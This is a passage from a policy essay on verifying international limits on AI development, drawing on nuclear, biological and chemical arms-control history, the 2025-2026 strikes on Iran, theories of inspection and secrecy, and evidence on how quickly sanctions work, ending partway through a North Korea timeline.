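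The comparison with cyberattacks is weak because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while automated research takes place inside a company. The line has also become harder to see since the comparison was made, as AI has taken over more of software development. A foreign intelligence service would have to distinguish a laboratory where AI does most of the research from one where it does all of it, and the laboratory's own managers might disagree about which kind they run.

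David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that better transparency would let states set earlier red lines. If the projections are right, a cyberattack could be fast enough, but only if the attacker already had access to the network and knew what to look for. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a key assumption that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress in time, and that the interruption would prevent superintelligence.

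That second requirement is difficult to meet once a model exists. Sabotage can delay a training run, and a missile can destroy the chips, but the developer may already have copied the model to another site. The attack would still reduce the computing power available to run the copy, which might delay the rival, but it would not return the rival to where it was before training.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the threat would deter a determined rival. A state that gives in loses its AI programme, just as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some states might race anyway, but argue that the threat would still push them towards less dangerous methods and make them spend money on protection, and that a refusal to negotiate would reveal their intentions. This is a reasonable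 defence of a policy for slowing a race, but a much weaker claim than that nobody would dare to build superintelligence.

Rehman and colleagues also fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, stresses how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They are right that states might attack each other's projects anyway. But they also want sabotage to become more acceptable under international norms, and a government that expected less condemnation might attack on weaker evidence.

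Deterrence of this kind requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, the only threat left would be missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore recommend that states avoid protecting their AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But companies also have to protect their models from criminals, and many of the defences they use would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

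### Why a short breakout time rewards striking early

The case for a preventive strike is simplest when a violator ignores every other form of pressure. An air force can act within hours of an order and destroy equipment that takes years to replace. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this reasoning to AI in 2023, writing in TIME that the parties to a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows military strikes as a last resort.

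A shorter breakout time makes waiting for proof more dangerous. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is secretly breaking out, and expects better evidence to settle the matter in three months. On an invented scale, a completed breakout would do the government 100 units of harm and a strike would do it 20, including the risk of war. For now, assume that the strike always works.

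| Expected cost | Breakout takes 12 months | Breakout takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for the evidence, then strike if necessary | 6 | 30 |

If the government has twelve months, it should wait for more evidence, because it will probably find that no strike is needed. If it has only two months, the evidence would arrive after the rival had finished, so on these numbers it should attack at once, even though there is a 70 percent chance that the rival is not breaking out.

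The result also depends on whether the strike works. If there is an even chance that the rival has hidden or copied what the strike is meant to destroy, the expected loss from striking immediately rises from 20 to 35, and the government does better to hold back even with a two-month breakout. Critics of preventive strikes on AI can therefore accept that the danger is serious and still oppose strikes if they think the target would survive.

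### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development. Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance. The United States joined shortly afterwards, and the 12-day air war damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

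Iran's parliament responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Any future inspection would need approval from the Supreme National Security Council, according to TRT World's *IAEA returns to Iran, but no deal yet on inspections*. Some inspectors returned in August to supervise refuelling at the Bushehr power station. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November they had inspected many of the undamaged facilities, but not the bombed ones.

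A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were attacked again. It is unclear how much damage these attacks added. In June 2026, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) gave the previous year's war as the cause of the damage at the sites closed to inspectors.

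Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June 2026 but gave conflicting accounts of whether it would let inspectors in, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). In mid-November, Iran still did not regard the war as over.

### What the strikes delayed

The strikes appear to have put Iran's main declared plants out of use for a long time. On 28 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facility. Without access, the agency presumably judged this from outside, so it could have missed work underground or at other sites.

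The estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% describes the stock on 13 June 2025, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that it is not a current inventory. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it could not say how large the stock was, what it consisted of, where it was, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. Most of the material was probably still at Isfahan, according to a Reuters report quoted in Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026).

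If Iran can still reach that uranium, it does not need to rebuild Natanz. One bomb's worth at 60% needs only about 50 more units of separative work, so a hidden plant with 600 first-generation centrifuges could in theory finish enriching it in a month. A plant with newer models would need fewer machines. If the strikes buried the uranium where Iran cannot recover it, the delay could be much longer.

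Inspectors also still do not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains any nuclear material. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the following day, when the attacks began.

### Iran's terms for letting inspectors return

In June 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to call on Iran to account for its uranium and allow access (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*). In a confidential report circulated in November, Grossi proposed a gradual return through technical steps. Libnanews found no sign in the published extracts that Iran had agreed to a timetable.

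On 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested the request was probably an attempt to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran's foreign ministry maintains that the country has never stopped meeting its obligations to the agency.

The same day, Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior official, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90% for propulsion. Stephen N R notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that this was not an official decision, and that there is no verified evidence of Iran using the gap in inspections to work towards a bomb. But the safeguards exemption for submarine fuel makes enrichment for propulsion a possible legal route to weapons-grade uranium.

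### Trading inspection for force

Supporters of the strikes can argue that inspection was no longer much use. Iran's breakout time was estimated at under a week, so even an immediate alarm would not have left governments time to negotiate or impose sanctions. Iran had also been restricting inspectors since 2021. Damaging the plants gave other states more time to act than inspection could have, provided Iran has no hidden plant and cannot easily reach its uranium.

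They lost track of where the uranium was. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, and by November 2026 the agency had not checked it for more than 16 months. In the timing condition, the strikes probably lengthened the breakout time (*B*), but by an amount nobody outside Iran can calculate. They also lengthened the detection time (*D*), and detection now depends almost entirely on foreign intelligence. A government relying on intelligence alone may feel pressed to strike again on weaker evidence than inspectors would have provided.

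Force also makes inspection harder to restore. Inspectors who verify a stockpile have to record where it is, and a government that expects more air raids will see their report as a list of targets. Schelling raised this problem in 2009 about proposals to store warheads under international supervision, because their locations could not stay secret if they were inspected. Gharibabadi's complaint about American weapons may be a pretext, but the IAEA could not remove the risk by promising confidentiality.

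Iran is an imperfect test of deterrence because it had no comparable ability to destroy American nuclear plants. Neither sabotage nor the long-standing threat of attack had kept it from building up its stock of uranium enriched to 60%. A contest between the United States and China over AI would be more even, which might make both more cautious but would also make any attack far more dangerous. Even against a much weaker country, the first campaign, which took 12 days, did not end the conflict. Another war followed eight months later, and by June 2026 it had led to Iranian attacks on Kuwait's main airport, disruption in the Strait of Hormuz and an American blockade of Iranian ports.

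Inspectors could eventually find out what happened to the uranium if Iran lets them in and its records survive, but not whether the strikes prevented a bomb. American intelligence had assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building one, and the attacks may have given its new leaders a stronger reason to want one.

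## Can a violation be found within months?

Foreign governments now depend mostly on their intelligence services to learn what Iran is doing with its uranium, and they cannot tell how long a new secret project there would go undetected. The main approaches to arms control make different assumptions about how quickly violations can be found. The consultants of 1946 expected inspectors of national plants to fail, the IAEA set detection goals of a month to a year, and current AI proposals assume that large hidden data centres can be found in time. Past secret programmes give some idea of which assumption is realistic.

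### How long past programmes stayed hidden

The delays below run from the start of the secret work to when outsiders had firm evidence of it. Some governments suspected it earlier.

| Secret activity | Began | Known abroad | Delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Late 1981 | Mid-1991 | Nearly 10 years | Inspections forced on Iraq after a war |
| Iraq's plan to build a bomb from inspected reactor fuel | August 1990 | August 1995 | 5 years | A defection |
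| Iran's centrifuge programme | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | An opposition group |
| Iran's enrichment plant near Qom | 2006 | September 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Soviet biological weapons, after the treaty banning them took effect | 1975 | 1989 | 14 years | A defector |
| South Africa's nuclear bombs | 1980s | 1993 | Up to 13 years | The government's own announcement |

Routine inspectors made none of these discoveries. South Africa is a special case because it joined the NPT only in 1991, so its bombs did not violate the treaty. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) describes how the government dismantled all seven devices and destroyed most of the records before telling anyone, which left inspectors to reconstruct the programme's history afterwards.

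The table may make detection look slower than it is, because it leaves out projects that governments never started for fear of inspectors. It also leaves out projects that nobody has found, and that omission would make detection look faster. A long delay in detection matters less when the secret work is slow, as it was in Iraq.

### Iraq's slow programme and its six-month plan

Before the 1991 war, the IAEA visited Iraq twice a year and saw only the buildings Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre, according to Thome (1992), a former safeguards official. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led inspections there after the war, as saying his predecessors had visited three or four buildings. Iraq had done most of its secret development work in another part of the centre, which no safeguards inspector had ever entered.

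Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, dates the enrichment programme to a decision in late 1981, a few months after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. Iraq spent more than $1 billion on at least five ways of enriching uranium, but by August 1990 its main plant was at least a year behind schedule and could not have produced a first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium before 1992. Outsiders took nearly ten years to find the programme, which was soon enough only because Iraq needed more than ten to produce a bomb. The war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait exposed the programme, and nobody knows when it would have been found otherwise.

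The invasion also led Iraq to try a much faster route to a bomb. In mid-August 1990 its leaders ordered engineers to build one within six months, using highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting and enriching some of it further. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq had about 26 kilograms of this uranium and later admitted that it had planned to divert it after the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990. Iraq made the attempt even though, on the council's figures, the fuel contained only about 18 kilograms of uranium-235, less than one significant quantity.

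With two visits a year, inspectors would next have come in about May 1991, three months after Iraq's target date for finishing a device. But Iraq was several months behind schedule when Allied bombing stopped the work in January, and it was unlikely to have finished before the summer. A visit in May might therefore still have caught the work, perhaps a few weeks or months before the device was complete.

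The world learned of Iraq's plan to divert the fuel only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left the country. Iraq expected Kamel to talk, so it made new declarations and handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. By then, inspectors had spent four years in Iraq with the right to go anywhere. However, Iraq never completed the diversion, and if the fuel had gone missing, inspectors would probably have noticed when they checked the accounts at their next visit.

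The inspectors were much quicker to uncover the enrichment programme. The UN Security Council gave them sweeping rights on 3 April 1991. During their second inspection, between 22 June and 4 July, they went at short notice to six sites besides Tuwaitha, according to an IAEA report. On 7 July, about three months after the inspectors received their powers, Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the UN that Iraq had decided to "give an account" of a programme he called peaceful, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Iraq kept denying any work on the weapon itself until October, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

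*Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) attributes the inspectors' speed to surprise visits, dust samples, intelligence from member states and a careful study of what Iraq had bought abroad. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office and had its record to defend, but the dates support the claim that inspectors with enough power can work fast. They were fast again when they returned in November 2002 after four years away. Within three months, using databases they had prepared during their absence, they dealt with most of the concerns that governments had raised. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though they wanted more time. The later American search found nothing to contradict this finding.

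### Exiles, spies and defectors

Iran's enrichment programme came to light in 2002 when, according to the environmental group Bellona, an opposition group exposed the plant Iran was building near Natanz and another nuclear site near Arak. Iran later told the IAEA that it had decided to develop centrifuges in 1985. Not all of this broke its safeguards agreement, which at the time did not require Iran to declare a plant until shortly before nuclear material arrived. Despite the 17-year delay, other governments still had years to respond, because they were lucky that Natanz was unfinished.

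The plant near Qom stayed secret for about three years, and Western agencies exposed it before it had enriched any uranium. That is the best result in the table for a hidden plant, and the agencies were already watching the country closely. Good intelligence can still miss what matters most. Kelley writes that Western agencies had a clear view of Libya's dealings with the Khan network, a nuclear smuggling ring run from Pakistan, before Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Yet the bomb drawings Libya had received surprised all of them.

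The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of it used civilian research institutes as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody outside the country could prove them wrong. Firm evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

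For ten years after the outbreak, governments had a visible sign of a violation but could not establish that one had occurred. In the timing condition, detection (*D*) had partly succeeded, but the finding (*C*) could not follow because no inspector had the right to visit the laboratory.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives inspectors that right. They routinely visit declared chemical plants, and any member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, so no single power has a veto. The accused state cannot refuse and must let inspectors into the site within about five days of their arrival in the country, but it may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect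 secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

The right to demand a challenge inspection is powerful on paper, and it avoids the veto that Baruch fought over. But no member used it in the convention's first 25 years, probably for political reasons, although several accused others of violations. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, gives its opponent a clean record and may face a similar demand in return.

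The IAEA has let a similar power fall into disuse. It may call for a special inspection when ordinary access is not enough, but Kelley counts only two minor uses, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agency prefers informal visits that both sides can describe as voluntary. These visits cause fewer disputes, but a state with something to hide can decline or delay them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. At a review conference that December, the United States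 proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

Members took up verification again in December 2022, when they put it on the agenda of a new working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, and the next review conference is due by 2027. Until members agree on verification measures, detection still depends on intelligence services, outbreaks and defectors.

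The two American objections, that there is too little inspection and that there is too much, are compatible if catching a cheat requires more access than a state can safely give.

### Why openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep paying for arms when an agreement could save both sides money. They argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in. In their theory, the obstacle is that inspectors also see things that would help an enemy, so openness makes the state more vulnerable to attack.

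Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps the agreement if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a month of secret work succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects that month's work. *S* is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* is what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of a month's work. The cheat loses the reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because the finished weapon becomes known. The left side is therefore the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

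With invented values of 10 for *S*, 30 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the detection rate the agreement needs rises steeply as the secret work gets faster.

| Chance of success per month | Average time to success | Chance of detection needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | 11% |
| 20% | 5 months | 38% |
| 30% | Just over 3 months | 71% |

The required detection rate more than triples when the time is halved from ten months to five. Spies and satellites might detect a hidden plant at a rate of 11% a month, but a rate of 71% probably requires people on the ground.

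A watched state is better off refusing inspectors if they would learn so much that the other state would rather attack than keep the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the watched state. A shorter breakout time raises the minimum access needed to deter cheating without raising the maximum that is safe.

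Coe and Vaynman also reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the timing condition. If inspection exposed no military secrets, they argue, an agreement would always be possible, even when the cheating state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the honest state would see the violation at once and respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. This argument works if both states start from the position they would have been in without the agreement, but it is weaker if the honest state has dismantled its weapons or paused a programme in which it was ahead, because that state must first make up the ground it lost by complying.

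### Saddam's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

Iraq after 1991 is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The security office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman find that Iraq obstructed inspectors almost entirely at sites like the palaces, and that Washington took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

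They conclude that without this danger Iraq would have opened up completely and the 2003 war would not have happened. That goes too far, because until the mid-1990s Iraq also had weapons programmes to hide, which is a simpler reason to obstruct inspectors. Kelley reports that Iraq did cooperate extensively in 2003, and the United States invaded anyway. By then American intelligence had concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that the programmes continued. Even very good access may fail to persuade a government that treats a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment.

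Britain's behaviour between the world wars fits the theory better. In 1932 the Admiralty opposed inspection because it would reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France saw the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Britain had no violation to hide, so it cannot have refused inspection to cover up cheating. The great powers did limit battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow their construction.

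### Where civil and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this conflict worst. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civil one, and by how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the two versions look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

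| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits agreed, with few obstacles to checking them | Warships and combat aircraft: limits checked by intelligence or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: no lasting limits |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban these in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, and that inspections would reveal too much about American military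 and civil satellites.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses and sits in isolated plants, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany discussed the NPT with the United States in 1967, its officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for Moscow, but their concern was limited to nuclear secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

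Biotechnology falls in the dead zone but still has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory because the convention has never had working verification. Chemistry is a mixed case because armies make little use of chemical weapons, while industry uses chemicals widely. Chemical companies therefore pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.

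The classification depends on judgement, and the same event can support more than one explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman, writing with Volpe, says that satellites had little to do with it, and that the two countries had begun to put military missiles in silos that looked nothing like civilian launch sites. Both changes happened in the same years, so this case cannot show which one made the limits possible. Which explanation is right matters for new technologies, because governments can buy better sensors but cannot easily make industry build its products differently from military ones.

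Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, since military and civil systems may differ only in their code. Their data cannot be used to test current proposals for limiting chips, because they left out components such as microprocessors on the grounds that a component is not itself a weapon. They note, though, that most of the technologies they excluded would also have been hard to distinguish, widely used and free of international limits. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest regulating harmful behaviour instead of capabilities. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done, so this approach would not help against a breakout.

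### What made the INF Treaty possible

The INF Treaty of 1987 is a good test because two hostile powers allowed each other's officers inside missile bases and outside a missile factory. In the first talks, between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories working on radar and stealth aircraft.

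The negotiators solved the problem by asking for more limited inspections. Under the American proposal, inspectors would watch a single production plant and use a sensor that could detect a banned missile as it left, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar device for two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missiles. The inspections were also due to end after a set period. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles, and they accepted the risk for the reasons Nitze gave publicly.

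Soviet leaders also had to change their minds. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Politburo decided that the generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but not dangerous. This helps to explain the treaty, but it also exposes a weakness in the theory. If leaders can decide within a few years that inspection is safe, the supposed danger depends partly on political will. Coe and Vaynman infer how dangerous inspection was from what officials believed, and officials who want an agreement have a motive to believe that the danger is small.

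The INF Treaty is weaker evidence about how quickly inspectors can find a violation. Its inspectors checked declared missiles, bases and factories, and never had the right to search the whole country. The inspections had ended 13 years before the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014.

Other cases of very intrusive access had special causes. The Allies supervised German disarmament after 1919, and the UN inspected Iraq after 1991, because both countries had lost wars. South Africa and Libya let inspectors in after deciding to give up their programmes. None of these cases is a model for an agreement between two undefeated powers that both want to keep their industries.

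### What would make detection fast enough

If breakout takes only months, inspectors need to watch a step that is slow and hard to disguise. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making bomb-grade material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The plants that make the material are large and few, whereas a state could do the weapons work quickly at any military base and pass it off as tests of conventional explosives. Monitoring the plants therefore requires less access and gives earlier warning.

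The choice of a target also determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors see. The INF negotiators could settle for monitoring one factory gate because inspectors only had to check whether a particular missile was coming out. A device that shows only "allowed" or "banned" may improve detection without making inspection a greater security risk. A neutral inspectorate could do the same if both sides trusted it to keep secrets, but the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq gives governments good reason to doubt that it would.

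Inspectors also need to use their rights regularly. Challenge and special inspections have fallen into disuse partly because each request is an accusation. Under the INF Treaty each side had a yearly quota of short-notice visits, so requesting one caused no offence. In Iraq the IAEA kept staff in Baghdad from August 1994 and routinely carried out unannounced inspections. Baute considers this far more effective than sending teams from Vienna. A permanent presence also removes the gap between visits that Iraq had planned to use in 1990.

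None of this finds a hidden site unless someone knows roughly where to look. Satellite pictures help inspectors prepare, but Baute found them far from enough to show whether nuclear work was going on. In most of the cases in the table, the decisive information came from people, which supports including whistleblower programmes in an AI agreement. But people come forward when it suits them, and Kamel left Iraq after a family quarrel, five years too late to warn anyone about the reactor fuel. Defectors may also invent or exaggerate, so inspectors have to be able to check their stories on the spot.

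Inspectors took about three months to force Iraq to reveal its enrichment programme, even under the best conditions on record, with unlimited access to a defeated country. If a breakout took six months, that would leave three months to agree on a response and make it work. The search would probably take longer in a country that still controlled its own borders. A hidden data centre with 100,000 leading chips could finish a very large training run in under two weeks, so inspectors would have to find it while its owner was still collecting the chips.

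## Do sanctions take effect before a breakout is complete?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in his Foreign Affairs article "After Detection—What?" that governments debating how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban had neglected what would happen next. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat, he wrote, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". His concern corresponds to two parts of the timing condition, the time needed to decide on a response (*C*) and the time the response needs to take effect (*E*). Good inspection does not shorten either.

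### Iklé's argument

Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND study, considers four consequences of a detected violation: the effect of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), he saw some role for political and economic sanctions but expected them to impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. They would also be hard to keep up, because the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies towards the violator. Iklé therefore thought such sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

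Military measures that only restore the balance deter poorly. If nobody responds in time, the violator wins, and if somebody does, it is no worse off than before. Suppose *q* is the chance that the violator escapes an effective response, *G* is what it then gains, and *L* is what it loses otherwise. Fear of the response deters it only if

(1 − *q*) × *L* > *q* × *G*

If the response only restores the balance, the loss *L* is zero and the condition always fails. The loss has to exceed a quarter of the gain if the chance of escape is 20%, and four times the gain if it is 80%. A late response counts as an escape, so a slower response requires a harsher penalty.

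Harsh penalties also burden the country injured by the violation. Iklé wrote that it would have to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race, and he doubted that governments would do so.

Forty years later, Roberts found that many treaties had organisations and procedures for dealing with violations. But most members of a worldwide treaty are not threatened by any particular violator. Middle Eastern states, for example, had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, adds that the US government tends to avoid acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

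### How often sanctions work, and how long they take

The best-known statistics come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 and divided them into 204 observations because some cases had several targets, goals or phases. The book scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the governments imposing sanctions got what they wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. It counted an observation as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this measure, sanctions were at least partly successful 34% of the time.

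| Goal | Successes | Average length of successes | Average length of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy changes | 22 of 43 (51%) | 3.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Regime change and democratisation | 25 of 80 (31%) | 5.4 years | 8.0 years |
| Stopping minor military adventures | 4 of 19 (21%) | 1.3 years | 6.1 years |
| Weakening military potential | 9 of 29 (31%) | 6.2 years | 11.7 years |
| Other major policy changes | 10 of 33 (30%) | 3.7 years | 9.8 years |
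| All | 70 of 204 (34%) | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Among the goals of sanctions, weakening a target's military potential is probably the closest to stopping a weapons programme, and sanctions that achieved it took more than six years on average. Some sanctions succeeded quickly, and the long cases may have taken longer because they were difficult from the start. Even so, a typical success takes several times longer than a one-year breakout.

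Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where relations between the two sides had been cordial and in 19% where they had been antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes against antagonistic countries also involved military force or the threat of it. A state that breaks out of an arms control agreement is more likely to be a rival than a friend.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the same data, which classed 40 of 115 cases as successes. Pape judged that force had settled 18 of the 40, and that in 8 there was no evidence that the target had made the concession demanded. He judged that another 6 were not economic sanctions and that 3 were impossible to assess. That left 5 successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

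Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed the recount, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The counts differ in large part because Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions contributed to the result, often alongside other measures, while Pape asked whether they could achieve it alone. Pape's question is more relevant to an agreement whose members hope to stop a violator without going to war.

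Iraq offers a rough test of how quickly sanctions work under unusually favourable conditions. In August 1990 the UN imposed an embargo that Hufbauer and colleagues call unprecedented in its coverage, with almost universal participation. In December two of them told Congress that it would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, but that history suggested waiting "one to two years", as Pape notes. Iraq's six-month plan to build a bomb from reactor fuel was running late, but might still have succeeded before the sanctions were expected to work. The embargo was meant to free Kuwait rather than stop the bomb plan, which outsiders did not know about.

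### Why successful threats leave no record

These statistics may underestimate the effect of sanctions because they leave out governments that were deterred by the threat alone. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Three would have decided against it anyway, and fear of sanctions dissuades 12 more. The remaining five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. A list of imposed sanctions would show one success in five, although the policy had prevented or stopped 13 of the 17 programmes that would have gone ahead without it.

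Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat credible, but have failed to halt programmes already under way. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to start one.

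Countries that depend on the United States often have American military protection too, which gives them less reason to want a bomb. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence because both faced serious threats and had already started programmes when American pressure persuaded them to hold off.

Miller finds that the states that fear sanctions most tend not to attempt a breakout. Those that do are therefore mostly states that expect to withstand sanctions. A credible threat of sanctions can reduce the number of breakouts without making sanctions work any faster against the ones that still occur.

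### North Korea, 1992–2017

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) lists five agreements that North Korea violated, as well as several UN resolutions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | IAEA inspectors find signs that North Korea has extracted more plutonium than it declared |
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea refuses a special inspection and announces that it will leave the NPT |
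| 11 May 1993 | The Security Council asks it to reconsider but imposes no sanctions |
| 11 June 1993 | North Korea suspends its withdrawal a day before it would take effect |
| May–June 1994 | It unloads about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, and the United States seeks sanctions |
| 21 October 1994 | In the Agreed Framework, it freezes its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors |
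| October–December 2002 | The United States accuses it of secretly enriching uranium, and it expels the inspectors |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the NPT again |
| 9 October 2006 | It tests its first nuclear bomb |
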